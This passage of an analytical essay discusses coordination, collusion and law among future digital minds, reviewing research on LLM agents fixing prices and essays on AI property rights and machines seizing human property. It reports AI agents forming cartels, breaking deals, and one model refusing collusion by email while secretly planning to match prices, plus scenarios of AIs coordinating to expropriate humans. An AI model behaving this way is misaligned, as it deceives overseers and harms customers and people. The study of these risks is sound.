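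The remaining option is a treaty, and Shulman proposes a way for two hostile states, each run by copies from a different lineage, to check that the other is keeping it. Each state contributes copies to joint inspection teams, which run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Every member can examine the incoming sensor data and can independently alert the outside world. Messages between the team and the outside are public and too short to hide a code. The inspectors regularly return to an earlier saved state, so they forget any military secrets they have seen. Shulman thinks that such teams could monitor every citizen, and that adding more and more superorganisms to the arrangement could produce a singleton.

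Hanson does not discuss these teams in his reply. This is a serious omission, because the teams do not depend on the two lineages sharing any values, since each side trusts only its own copies. He can hardly object that the method is impossible, because his own police spurs work in a similar way.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raises several difficulties with treaties. Digital minds could design a weapon without leaving much physical evidence. Reliable lie detection would help, but a leader could order her subordinates to cheat and then erase her own memory of the order. Regular tests of officials would catch this only if the tests began before anyone could arrange it. Inspectors may also discover a violation too late, when the cheat is already strong enough to ignore the other signatories. The signatories could prevent that by creating an enforcement agency more powerful than any of them,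 but Bostrom points out that such an agency would be a singleton.

The parties must also agree on how to divide the gains. Two people who could make a dollar by cooperating will make nothing if each insists on sixty cents. Machines might be able to bind themselves to a demand in a way others could verify, so the first to move could commit to accepting no less than 99 per cent. Others could commit in advance to refusing unfair offers. Bostrom sees no clear reason why this bargaining would long delay an agreement that was otherwise going to happen, but he allows that bargaining might fail and lead to a war that never ends. A few city-states should be able to reach an agreement more easily than a thousand clans, so the growth of large blocs would help indirectly.

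Coordination may also have a deadline. Shulman thinks emulations could feasibly unite only before they spread into space. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on institutions for new problems, including a legal framework for claims to resources beyond Earth.

In the "Detour" section of his 2004 essay, Bostrom describes how a general war over resources might lead to agreement. Agents would probably not divide neatly into eudaemonic ones and their competitors, because each would look for useful allies. Advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance, and prove it, by letting others scan their minds and control their motives. Rival coalitions would then compete for uncommitted agents, and some eudaemonic agents might get good terms from the side that went on to win. These agents would be safe for good because nobody could change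 sides afterwards. Bostrom regards this as a wasteful and risky way to reach a singleton that agents could have created without fighting.

The eudaemonic agents would bargain from a weak position, since by assumption they produce less than their rivals. A coalition would offer them the most when it was closely matched with its opponents, and very little once it was clearly winning. A commenter on the post *When does competition lead to recognisable values* accepts that competition may favour trust and coalitions, but sees no good reason to be confident that the coalitions would include humans, or machines with experiences that matter.

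Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) doubt that unity would be productive at all. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they argue that machine intelligence will develop as a society of many different minds, including humans. They point out that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, trained only to give correct answers, began to produce internal debates between distinct points of view, which made the models more accurate. They also want governments to use AI systems with different values to check one another. If they are right, Dai's economy run by copies of one AI would lose the benefits of disagreement.

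But a varied society can still have a single authority at the top. Bostrom counts a democratic world government as a singleton, however much its citizens disagree, and the debates that Evans and colleagues describe take place inside a single model. Even a policy of keeping the world divided might need a singleton. In *[link] Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a forum discussion, one participant suggested that a monopolies commission would break up any group that grew too large. Someone, apparently Shulman, replied that a commission able to overcome every local challenge would be a singleton. Even without a commission, rivals could partly restrain whichever group was strongest by joining forces against it.

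A global treaty might not raise wages either. Two superorganisms might inspect each other's territory for weapons without ever discussing how many copies either could make. They have a strong shared interest in avoiding war, but would have much less reason to limit copying if their members were content to work for subsistence and accept deletion afterwards. If competition had already produced such members, the superorganisms able to agree on a limit might no longer want one.

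## Do competing AI agents collude in experiments?

No one can yet test whether emulated minds would collude, but researchers can put copies of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, in charge of rival firms and watch the prices they set. In most of these experiments, small groups of AI agents kept prices above the competitive level, often without communicating. How far above depended on the number of sellers, their instructions, and how closely each could follow the others' prices.

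In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues found similar behavior in simpler programs. They showed that Q-learning, which learns by trial and error which price pays best in each situation, could learn to keep prices high. But it needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked whether language models would also keep prices high, without these drawbacks.

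### Two sellers who cannot talk

In the main experiment, two agents running on GPT-4 sold competing products for 300 rounds. After every round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and it could leave itself notes for the next round. It had no other contact with its rival. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but they did not mention cooperation or retaliation, or say that the rival was a computer program.

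Suppose each unit costs $1 to produce. If each seller charges the price that earns it the most given the other's current price, both charge $1.47 and earn $22.29 a round. Economists call $1.47 the Nash price, and it is the competitive benchmark here. A monopolist who owned both products would charge $1.92 and earn $33.75 a round on each.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first told the agents not to do anything that undermined profitability. The second reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Even with this reminder, prices averaged $1.69 over the last 50 rounds. The first set led to higher prices still, sometimes above $1.92, and profits close to the monopoly level.

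In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. Prices averaged $1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Profits averaged $27.19, only about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit.

Agents can also collude as buyers. In another of the paper's experiments, two agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both. Competition should push both bids up to the item's value and leave no profit. When the instructions pointed out that lower bids mean higher profits, the agents often bid well below the item's value, and their profit averaged 11.5 per cent of that value. When the instructions pointed out that higher bids win more often, their profit was 0.6 per cent. If the bidders were employers and the item were an hour of an em's work, this kind of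 collusion would lower her wage.

### How a price stays high without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the others to respond to a price cut, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose both sellers in the GPT-4 market charge $1.92. By the paper's demand formula, one of them could cut its price to about $1.66 and earn about $41 that round instead of $33.75. If its rival then competes too, each earns $22.29 a round. The seller that cut its price first gains about $7 once and loses about $11 in every later round. It can work this out without a message from its rival if it has a reason to expect a response.

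Fish and colleagues tested whether concern about price wars affected the agents' prices. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. This raised prices by about 4 cents on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The effect is small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

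The agents' retaliation was also mild. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, an agent typically answered a rival's 10-cent cut by lowering its own price by about 1 cent in the next round. If it answered larger cuts in the same proportion, a seller who cut from $1.92 to $1.66 and stayed there would still earn about $39 a round once the rival had fully responded, so undercutting would have raised its profit. Some of the high prices probably came from agents that settled on a profitable price and stopped looking for a better one.

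Such caution might not last if firms copy whichever agent earns more. Fish and colleagues had two agents compete, one with each set of instructions. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the agent reminded about undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival. Copying that agent would spread the instructions that led to lower prices.

A price above the competitive level may also result from poor trading. *Double auctions*, in which buyers and sellers both post offers, usually bring human traders close to the competitive price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that markets of language-model agents converge less well on that price, and treats collusion as only one possible reason.

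### When the cheapest seller takes everything

Some customers in the GPT-4 market stay with the more expensive seller. If one seller cuts its price to $1.66 while its rival charges $1.92, the first gets about 62 per cent of potential buyers and the rival keeps 22 per cent. Hanson's contract lawyer faces harsher competition, because a copy who charges slightly less can do all the work.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied this harsher kind of market, in which the seller with the lowest price gets every customer. They first paired each of seven conventional learning programs with itself and with each of the others. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached the competitive region, where the price is close to cost.

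Pairs of language-model agents did not always keep prices high. When each agent set a new price every round and saw the full record of its rival's prices, both kept prices well above cost. In another version, each agent saw only a summary of its own past profits, and every 25 rounds it chose a set of prices and how often to use each one. These agents, whose instructions did not ask them to coordinate, moved towards the competitive price.

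Bichler and colleagues also mixed different kinds of agent. In some of these markets, one agent held a high price and the other learned to sell just below it without being able to see it. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win some customers, then raised it again. Both prices could stay above cost, although the agents never settled on a common price. The researchers avoid the word "collusion" for these results because of its legal meaning.

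Of these experiments, this one most resembles the market in Hanson's footnote. It suggests that two sellers might not undercut each other down to cost, even when either could take the whole market.

### More sellers, and less similar ones

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers from two to five. All the agents ran on the same 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise profit, giving later rounds slightly less weight. Each market ran for up to 1,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated it ten times. Costs and demand followed the same formula as in the GPT-4 experiment.

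Keppo and colleagues compare every result with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under their demand formula, the competitive price falls as more sellers join, so the table uses a separate benchmark for each row.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Excess over competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 46% |
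| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 15% |

Collusion was most successful with three sellers, who reached the full monopoly price. With four, prices took much longer to settle and were far lower. With five, prices never settled within 1,000 rounds, so the figure given is the average of the lowest price in the final round. The researchers report an excess of only 3 per cent for five sellers and conclude that collusion failed. But even the lowest price was 15 per cent above the five-seller benchmark, so competition had weakened collusion without eliminating it.

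The excess was also smaller when the two sellers differed. It fell from 22 to 10 per cent when one agent had instructions to consider only the current round, and to 7 per cent when one could not see the other's past prices. A language model paired with a Q-learning program never reached a stable high price, and the excess was between 2 and 8 per cent. The language model repeatedly tried to hold a steady price, but the Q-learning program's price kept fluctuating.

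A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price. A smaller version of the same model, with 14 billion parameters, eventually followed the larger one's steady price, and the pair ended 21 per cent above the competitive level. Reaching that price took 458 rounds on average, compared with 195 for two large models.

When some of the two-seller tests were repeated with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents reached a price of $2.31, which is 57 per cent above the competitive price and well above what a monopolist would charge. At that price each would earn only about 7 per cent more than by competing. A large price increase can therefore be a sign of clumsy as well as successful collusion.

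### When the agents can talk

The company Andon Labs runs longer business simulations in which agents each manage a vending machine at the same location, can email one another, and try to finish with as much money as possible. Andon Labs counts price agreements but does not compare prices with a competitive or monopoly benchmark, so these tests are better evidence of whether agents will form a cartel than of how much customers lose.

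Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in one of these tests. The later Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described five runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel but finished behind both competitors, of which only Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude.

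Andon Labs then ran 24 more simulations of other businesses. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. So these results are good evidence that both models sometimes fix prices, but weaker evidence that one does so more often than the other.

Agreements were also easy to break. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. The agents paid $1.50 for each bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell it for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that the blogger Reece (2026)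 quotes.

The price cut reduced Sol's profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64. If the three machines had been sharing customers equally and every customer then chose the cheapest, Sol's total profit would have almost tripled. This potential gain is the temptation in the cartel condition, although few real customers would walk to another machine to save a cent.

An agent can also refuse explicit collusion while planning to collude tacitly. According to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, Fable 5 once refused by email to join a price-fixing agreement while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. The refusal would have looked honest to a regulator who read only the emails.

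Researchers have seen explicit price-fixing in auctions too. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, three sellers who had a chat channel traded with three buyers for eight rounds. With every model tested, the sellers used the channel to agree on minimum prices without being asked.

A larger experiment, *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), had five sellers and five buyers trade for 30 rounds. The sellers valued each lot of metal at $80 and the buyers at $100, and each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4.1. Groups that also included Claude 3.7 Sonnet were not always less likely to collude. Collusion is hard to infer from the price alone. If each trader had one lot to buy or sell, any price from $80 to $100 would match supply with demand, so a price of $98 could result from collusion or ordinary bargaining.

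### Telling agents not to collude

Explicitly telling agents not to collude can prevent collusion very effectively. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, which was below the competitive price and barely above cost. Either agent could have more than tripled its profit by raising its price to about $1.33, so the instruction had also stopped each agent from pursuing its own profit effectively. The researchers note that firms might not want to give such an instruction, and regulators might be unable to check that they had.

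A model may consider colluding even when it knows that collusion is wrong. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it under the name "market stabilization". Andon Labs found that it often excused misconduct on the grounds that its customers were simulated. Hanson expects an em who suspects a test to behave especially loyally, but Fable 5 seems to have been less careful because it knew it was being tested, so it might collude less in a real shop.

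Regulatory oversight also made sellers less likely to collude in the 2025 double auctions. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites a study by Syrnikov and colleagues in which curbing collusion required strict enforcement by an institution.

### Copies of a model and members of a clan

In the pricing experiments, two GPT-4 agents work for different firms, and each has instructions to maximise its own firm's profit. The agents start out as alike as two copies of one emulated accountant, but they are not a clan in Hanson's sense, because a clan member who undercuts the others loses money for her own clan.

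In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, five sellers all running on the same model held prices up less well than three did. If having the same mind were enough to make copies act as one seller, the number of copies should have made no difference. A clan acts as one seller because of its contract or the shared loyalty that Shulman predicts, and the agents in these experiments had neither.

Sellers did not need a common origin to collude. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are different models, and Sol persuaded models from two other companies to accept its price floor, though Sol itself broke the deal. Comparing each agent with a whole clan therefore makes more sense than comparing it with one clan member. On that comparison, a trade with only two or three competing clans looks vulnerable to tacit collusion over wages, especially if every clan can see what the others charge.

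Ems still differ from these pricing agents in important ways. An em sells her own labour and lives on what she earns, whereas a pricing agent's profits go to the firm. An em who cannot find work may lose her hardware, which gives her a reason to undercut that no agent in these markets had. She also learns on the job and gradually becomes less like her fellow copies, while the GPT-4 agents kept only their notes and the recent market record between rounds.

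### From five sellers to a million

None of these experiments let new sellers enter when profits were high, so they don't test the best reason for thinking a wage cartel would fail. Three agents that hold a price of $2.00 for hundreds of rounds might lose their customers as soon as a fourth seller offers $1.50. An experimenter could test this by adding a seller whenever profits rose above a fixed cost of entry, and by letting successful sellers copy themselves.

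The markets are also small and simple. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* describes this kind of study as heavily restricted, often with only two agents and fixed rules for interaction. Prices were lower with five sellers than with three, which supports Hanson's view that larger numbers make collusion harder, but this result cannot be extrapolated to a thousand clans or a million copies. With five sellers, prices were still above the competitive level after 1,000 rounds, and the experiment cannot show whether they would have stayed there.

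These results are even weaker evidence about joint seizure. An agent that holds its price at $1.80 is earning money for its owner at customers' expense, as the researchers told it to. To take part in a seizure, it would have to turn against its owner and join other agents in a single coordinated theft. An agent willing to do one kind of wrong may not be willing to do another. Fable 5 lied to suppliers and fixed prices, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it.

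## Would law hold, and what would it leave unprotected?

The scenarios depend heavily on law, and little else in them would hold if the strongest digital minds could ignore it whenever it suited them. Hanson's lenders finance copies only because courts can make borrowers repay, and his clans recover the cost of training because members honour their contracts. Humans who can no longer earn a living rely on courts to protect what they own. Law also lets rivals bid for the same land or hardware instead of fighting over it.

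### Choosing a country to retire to

Hanson defended this reliance on law in a 2009 piece, *Prefer Law to Values*. He had asked his law and economics students what sort of future robots they would like, and most wanted weak ones that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop around the same time were more willing to accept powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought the experts had overlooked the broader issue.

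He compares choosing robots to choosing a new country. Someone who had to emigrate would look for a place where her skills were in demand, good things were cheap and thieves were kept in check. Peace and prosperity would usually matter far more to her than the residents' values, so she would hardly choose by reading surveys of those values. They would still matter a little, since a keen hiker might prefer neighbours who stay off the trails.

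Hanson argues that until machines become vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be as capable as possible, because capable, law-abiding machines make good trading partners. Once machines are far ahead, people are more like retirees choosing a country. They have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the residents to respect property. If the machines keep peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans, Hanson thinks humans could have a long and prosperous future, however strange the machines' world becomes.

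The protection comes from humans and machines sharing the same law. Machines that rely on a rule to protect their own savings have a reason to keep that rule, even if they care nothing for humans. But retirees today are also voters and relatives, and the young expect to grow old, so the comparison does not show how much of retirees' safety comes from law alone.

### When the strong gain by respecting the weak

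The AI researcher Katja Grace at first doubted that law could restrain machines much more powerful than people, then partly changed her mind. She begins with the argument that a powerful machine seems to gain by killing a human and taking their property whenever the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is worth more than anything the human might produce with it. That could become true soon after machines overtake people. But this argument considers only one machine and one person, and Grace asks what changes when there are many of each.

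Without law, the strongest coalition robs everyone else, and the fighting harms all sides. Grace describes law as a very large group's advance commitment to side with the victim in any smaller conflict. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must then persuade most of that group to switch sides at the same time. Each person the plotters approach could report them, and risks punishment for keeping quiet. Many of the winners also have to worry about being next, as in Hanson's comparison with short and tall people.

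A simple calculation shows how strong this second deterrent could be. Suppose a thousand equally rich clans own 99 per cent of all wealth and humans own the other 1 per cent. If the clans seize the humans' share and divide it equally, each becomes about 1 per cent richer. A clan should refuse to take part if it thinks the seizure would add more than about 1 percentage point to its own risk of losing everything. If humans owned half of all wealth, each clan would double its wealth, and the added risk would have to exceed 50 percentage points to deter it. Humans may therefore be safer from seizure as their share of wealth shrinks.

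Neither deterrent depends on human psychology, but law may also be supported by people's compassion and tendency to conform, which might. The safety of the elderly is weak evidence for the power of law, since most people would not want to rob them anyway. Grace suggests looking instead at groups that many people would willingly rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thinks law usually leaves them much better off than they would be without it, though she says she has not studied the question closely.

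Grace also identifies two ways the protection could fail. Three agents who together match the power of everyone else can plan a takeover far more easily than millions can. An obvious dividing line between groups is also dangerous. If everyone can see where the robbery would stop, plotters can expect support from their own side without secret talks, and the robbery need not set a precedent for attacks on anyone else. Grace therefore thinks humans would be safer among many different kinds of machine and human-machine mixtures, all under one legal system. Separate laws for humans and machines would make the line between them more obvious.

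In another response to Hanson, Grace gives a different reason to emphasise law: outsiders can check whether a machine obeys it. To verify that a very intelligent machine is pursuing good values, an observer would have to judge whether its surprising actions serve those values. Seeing whether it has broken a simple rule is much easier. Governments already treat companies this way. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a factory gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but could hardly establish whether its policy on breaks was the best possible by everyone's values. Grace makes an exception for a first AI so powerful that only its programmer has any influence over the outcome, because its values might then matter most.

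### An exception for the weak alone

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, argues that machines could respect one another's property and still take ours, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for collecting his hens' eggs. Machines might also be able to make deals by inspecting one another's minds for honesty, or by jointly building a new AI that both sides trust, and humans could not safely take part in such deals. The essay compares human ownership of a machine economy to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. It would be surprising if the city's human residents never took control, though nobody can say when they would.

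Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks the exception would harm the machines too much. He points out that 49 American states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide about $1 trillion of property. In his view, they refrain mainly because everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing. He cites the collapse of the Russian economy after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories in 1918.

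That collapse is poor evidence here because Russia was also fighting a civil war, and because the Bolsheviks took property from people who were using it to produce things, whereas digital minds would be taking it from owners who no longer produced anything. Assadi's discussion of Native Americans is a closer comparison, and a less reassuring one. He argues that expelling the Cherokees from their land was costly because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened later wars. But these costs arose in dealings with other tribes, and white Americans went on trusting one another's property deeds. The essay about mice predicts this kind of exception.

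Assadi accepts that total expropriation may have benefited the colonisers of Tasmania. A much more powerful society suddenly met a small and isolated one with which it shared no legal system. He infers that humans are in most danger if a distinct and very powerful society of machines appears suddenly, and in less danger if many kinds of machine gradually join human firms and markets.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) asked Assadi why machines would not simply take the property of everyone who produces nothing. The less capable machines would still be useful, so they could support this rule without fear. Assadi replied that those machines would also become obsolete one day and would then live on their savings, just as humans would. They therefore could not safely support a rule that lets others take property from those who don't work.

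This reply suits emulations well. Hanson expects the em era to end when engineers can build something more capable, so a far-sighted em should expect to end up in the position humans are in now. But Filan pointed out that the reply depends on continued progress. Minds at the limit of what technology allows would not fear obsolescence. Assadi answered that fashions and ways of organising companies might keep changing even then, and that the best minds would still need the others to work for them. If, say, the best minds did 60 per cent of the work and robbed humans, the lesser minds who did the rest might strike or demand higher pay. Filan objected that the best minds could take the lesser ones' computers too, and run more copies of themselves. Copying makes this kind of conquest more tempting than it is among humans, who cannot fill captured territory with copies of themselves.

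The legal scholar Chiao (2024) argues in *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* that general rules are valuable to humans because we remember little, favour our friends and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those limits therefore have less reason to value law. An em clan that can test a saved mind's loyalties and then copy it a million times is already free of some of those limits.

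Assadi expects machines to coordinate better than people but not perfectly. Even fully rational parties can fail to agree when each has secrets worth keeping, or when neither can bind its future self. Neural networks are opaque, so sharing their code would not reveal everything, and one party could hide a flaw in a jointly built enforcer. These are good reasons to expect that rival clans will still need property law among themselves, but weaker reasons to expect that law to include humans, because agreeing once to exclude one clearly marked group takes much less coordination than running an economy without property. The argument from law is strongest when power is widely spread, machines vary greatly, and most of them expect to become obsolete eventually.

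### Machines designed to obey

All of this assumes that machines obey the law only when doing so benefits them. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors, proposes giving AI agents a strong motive to obey the law for its own sake. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their owners loyally and break the law whenever they expect to get away with it. A henchman may look law-abiding most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid a search. It would act differently from a law-following agent only when a crime became both profitable and safe, as robbing humans might.

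The proposal would impose legal duties on AI agents without necessarily giving them rights, and it would not require them to obey every minor regulation. It presents the case for these duties as strongest where AI agents do the work of government officials. It suggests that developers might have to show that an agent follows the law before a government could use it. It also considers technical measures to keep henchmen off large computing systems.

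Other legal scholars want to use law to teach AI systems. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, describes law as a coach as well as an umpire, because centuries of cases deal with how an agent should interpret instructions and whose interests it should serve. For example, an AI told to find a cheap hotel room could learn from the law that it must not blackmail the hotelier. He and several colleagues set out a wider research programme in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026).

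If engineers can make a machine respect the law, they can presumably give it other values too. One reason to stop at law is Grace's point that people who did not build the machine can still check whether it keeps the rules. Another is that people with different values can agree to demand legality.

But competition would work against the proposal. O'Keefe and his co-authors expect a market for henchmen by default, and if henchmen earn more, owners will run more copies of them. Law-following agents might also carry out a legal seizure of human property. If a legislature cancelled human property titles by the proper procedure, these agents would have no legal ground for refusing to enforce the change, unless a constitution they also obeyed forbade it.

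Copying makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. A spur could commit fraud and end an hour later, leaving no defendant. *How to Count AIs* addresses how to tell AI agents apart when assigning liability. Hanson expects members of a clan to share legal liability, which would partly make up for the missing defendant because a court could fine the clan.

### Giving machines something to lose

Machines might also support the law because it protects them. *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that once AIs outcompete humans economically, everything humans can hope for depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. AIs therefore need to benefit from working within those institutions.

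The choice of rights matters because some rights may not keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, first consider a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. In their simple game, a hostile human tries to destroy the AIs if they have no rights, and exploits their labour if they have basic rights of this kind.

| What happens | Payoffs with no rights (AIs / humans) | Payoffs with basic rights (AIs / humans) |
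|---|---|---|
| Both sides are hostile | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Only the AIs are hostile | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Only the humans are hostile | 0 / 5,000 | 1,500 / 3,500 |
| Neither side is hostile | 3,000 / 3,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

With no rights, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1,000. Basic rights change one row, so AIs who expect exploitation now get 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by rebelling, and they obey. Humans who expect obedience get 3,500 by exploiting the AIs and 3,000 by leaving them alone, so they choose exploitation. This outcome is peaceful, but if humans became kinder and left the AIs alone, the AIs would get 5,000 by attacking.

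The peace also depends on the size of the payoffs. Suppose a one-sided attack with no rights in force were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To keep the AIs obedient, humans would have to leave them more than 1,000 of that total, keeping less than 2,999 for themselves. Humans would then prefer to leave the AIs alone, and the AIs would attack. No version of the basic rights could prevent this. AIs might also doubt that humans would keep a promise that costs them money, especially if humans feared that the AIs were growing stronger.

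Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Each voluntary trade leaves both sides better off, so the prospect of many future trades can be worth more than anything either side could seize today. A court can also punish an AI that has savings by taking them away.

This works only while humans have something to sell that an attacker could not take. Killing humans destroys their labour but leaves their land just as useful to whoever seizes it. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI time may become so valuable that AIs hire humans for lesser tasks, even tasks that AIs do better. But if digital minds can be copied cheaply, an hour of a digital mind's time costs little more than the hardware it runs on. Humans might still find some work, but an attacker would hardly pass up much property to preserve so little trade.

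Assadi's version does not depend on humans working, because it relies on the machines' fear for their own property. He adds that a right to wages for AIs would encourage developers to make AIs with suitable values, since a company could recover its training costs only from AIs willing to share their earnings. Filan objected that a developer who could ensure this willingness could probably make AIs do anything else it wanted, which would make the rights unnecessary. Assadi answered that later generations of AIs might drift from the values of the first. He hopes that by then they would own enough to want property law to survive.

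### What secure property cannot protect

Even if the law holds, eudaemonic agents might need more than its protection. In his 2004 essay, Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would sustain conscious, playful lives in the long run, although people who value such lives can spend their own money on them and nobody today thinks the state must subsidise consumption to stop people investing too much.

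His first reason is that property may be insecure. Fitter competitors might rob eudaemonic agents outright or influence governments to pass laws in their own favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gained because they are less productive. Perfect enforcement would stop the robbery but not the unfair legislation, since courts would enforce unfair laws too.

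Bostrom also worries that the owners' values may drift. Even a law that protected their fortunes for a million years would not keep them interested in things like music. For eudaemonic agents to persist, they would have to live indefinitely without changing their tastes, or have descendants who shared those tastes almost exactly. Otherwise, a striver would have to become eudaemonic for every eudaemonic agent who became a pure striver. If 1 per cent of eudaemonic agents became strivers in each generation and none changed back, 37 per cent would remain after 100 generations and less than 1 per cent after 500.

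Bostrom suggests a partial remedy he calls a safety pact. Before altering her mind, an upload could appoint a copy of herself to watch the process, with the power to reverse it within a set time if she would not have wanted the result. A court could enforce such a pact. The pact suits a single planned change better than slow drift over centuries, during which the copy might drift too.

The remaining reason is the free-rider problem. Suppose the million people in Bostrom's example would each pay $100 to ensure that eudaemonic beings survive, and the cost is $50 million. Together they value that survival at $100 million, twice the cost, but a person who contributes $50 pays for only a millionth of it, which is worth a hundredth of a cent to her. Ordinary contract law cannot make her pledge the money, although courts can enforce a pledge once she has made it.

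### Burning the cosmic commons

Even if courts protected every existing owner, most of the universe would still be unclaimed. Bostrom thinks eudaemonic agents might claim some of it, but that more efficient rivals would eventually reach new territory before them.

He takes this race from Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Hanson asked whether a wave of alien colonists could have passed through our part of the universe and left it looking as empty as it does. In his model, space contains scattered "oases", such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Technology no longer changes, and nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first seed to land takes possession. Colonists differ in what they want and are free to act on it, and the process goes on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

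Suppose one colony launches 1,000 seeds and two of them survive to found new colonies. Another lineage builds faster seeds, which are more expensive and fail more often, so that only one survives from each colony. This second lineage does not grow in number, but it reaches each new region earlier, and eventually it has the front to itself. In Hanson's notation, the colonists at the front are those who achieve the highest value of

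x / T, subject to R / (C × A) ≥ 1

where x is the distance a seed travels, T is the time from one landing to the next, R is what a colony can spend on seeds, C is the cost of each seed and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. At the highest speed, R / (C × A) is exactly 1. However many seeds a colony launches, only one on average founds a new colony.

Competition at the front also rewards tougher seeds, so colonists would spend enormous sums on them. Suppose a seed faces the same risk of destruction in every kilometre and has a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving the whole trip. Halving the risk per kilometre raises that chance to one in a million, so a million of these tougher seeds are worth a trillion ordinary ones. Halving the risk again raises the chance to one in a thousand.

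Selection leaves little for any purpose but expansion. While a colony is growing fast, it does best to reinvest everything. Once its growth slows to the rate at which seeds lose value through delay, it does best to spend nearly all its capital on launching them. Colonists who kept back a share for art or leisure would launch fewer seeds, or launch them later, and fall behind the front. Those who fell behind by accident but kept their ancestors' preferences would hurry to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation.

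Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry have no use for resources that take a long time to exploit, which may include most of a star's light and mass. They might therefore leave much for slower settlers, although Hanson says he has not properly analysed later waves of colonists with different preferences.

The outcome also depends on how many rounds of selection take place. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short journeys, so competition has many generations to change their behaviour. Probes that travelled very long distances directly would go through few generations and might need only limited resources. In a later account, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) makes the result depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

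Hanson's 1998 paper leaves property rights among colonies to future research, but the model shows that if a colony could own a distant star before reaching it, arriving first would bring no advantage. Its members could travel slowly, keep most of their resources and settle the star when it suited them. Owners who valued growth above everything might still buy most of the stars, but eudaemonic sellers could spend the money on lives they valued.

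Enforcement would be difficult because seeds travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. If thieves launched a seed at 99 per cent of that speed towards a star 100 light-years away, it would arrive after 101 years. Light from the launch would arrive after 100 years, giving anyone at the star only a year's warning. If the star were empty, nobody would be there to see the warning, so the owner would need to post guards beforehand or have some way to punish the people who sent the seed.

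## How would humans and digital minds live?

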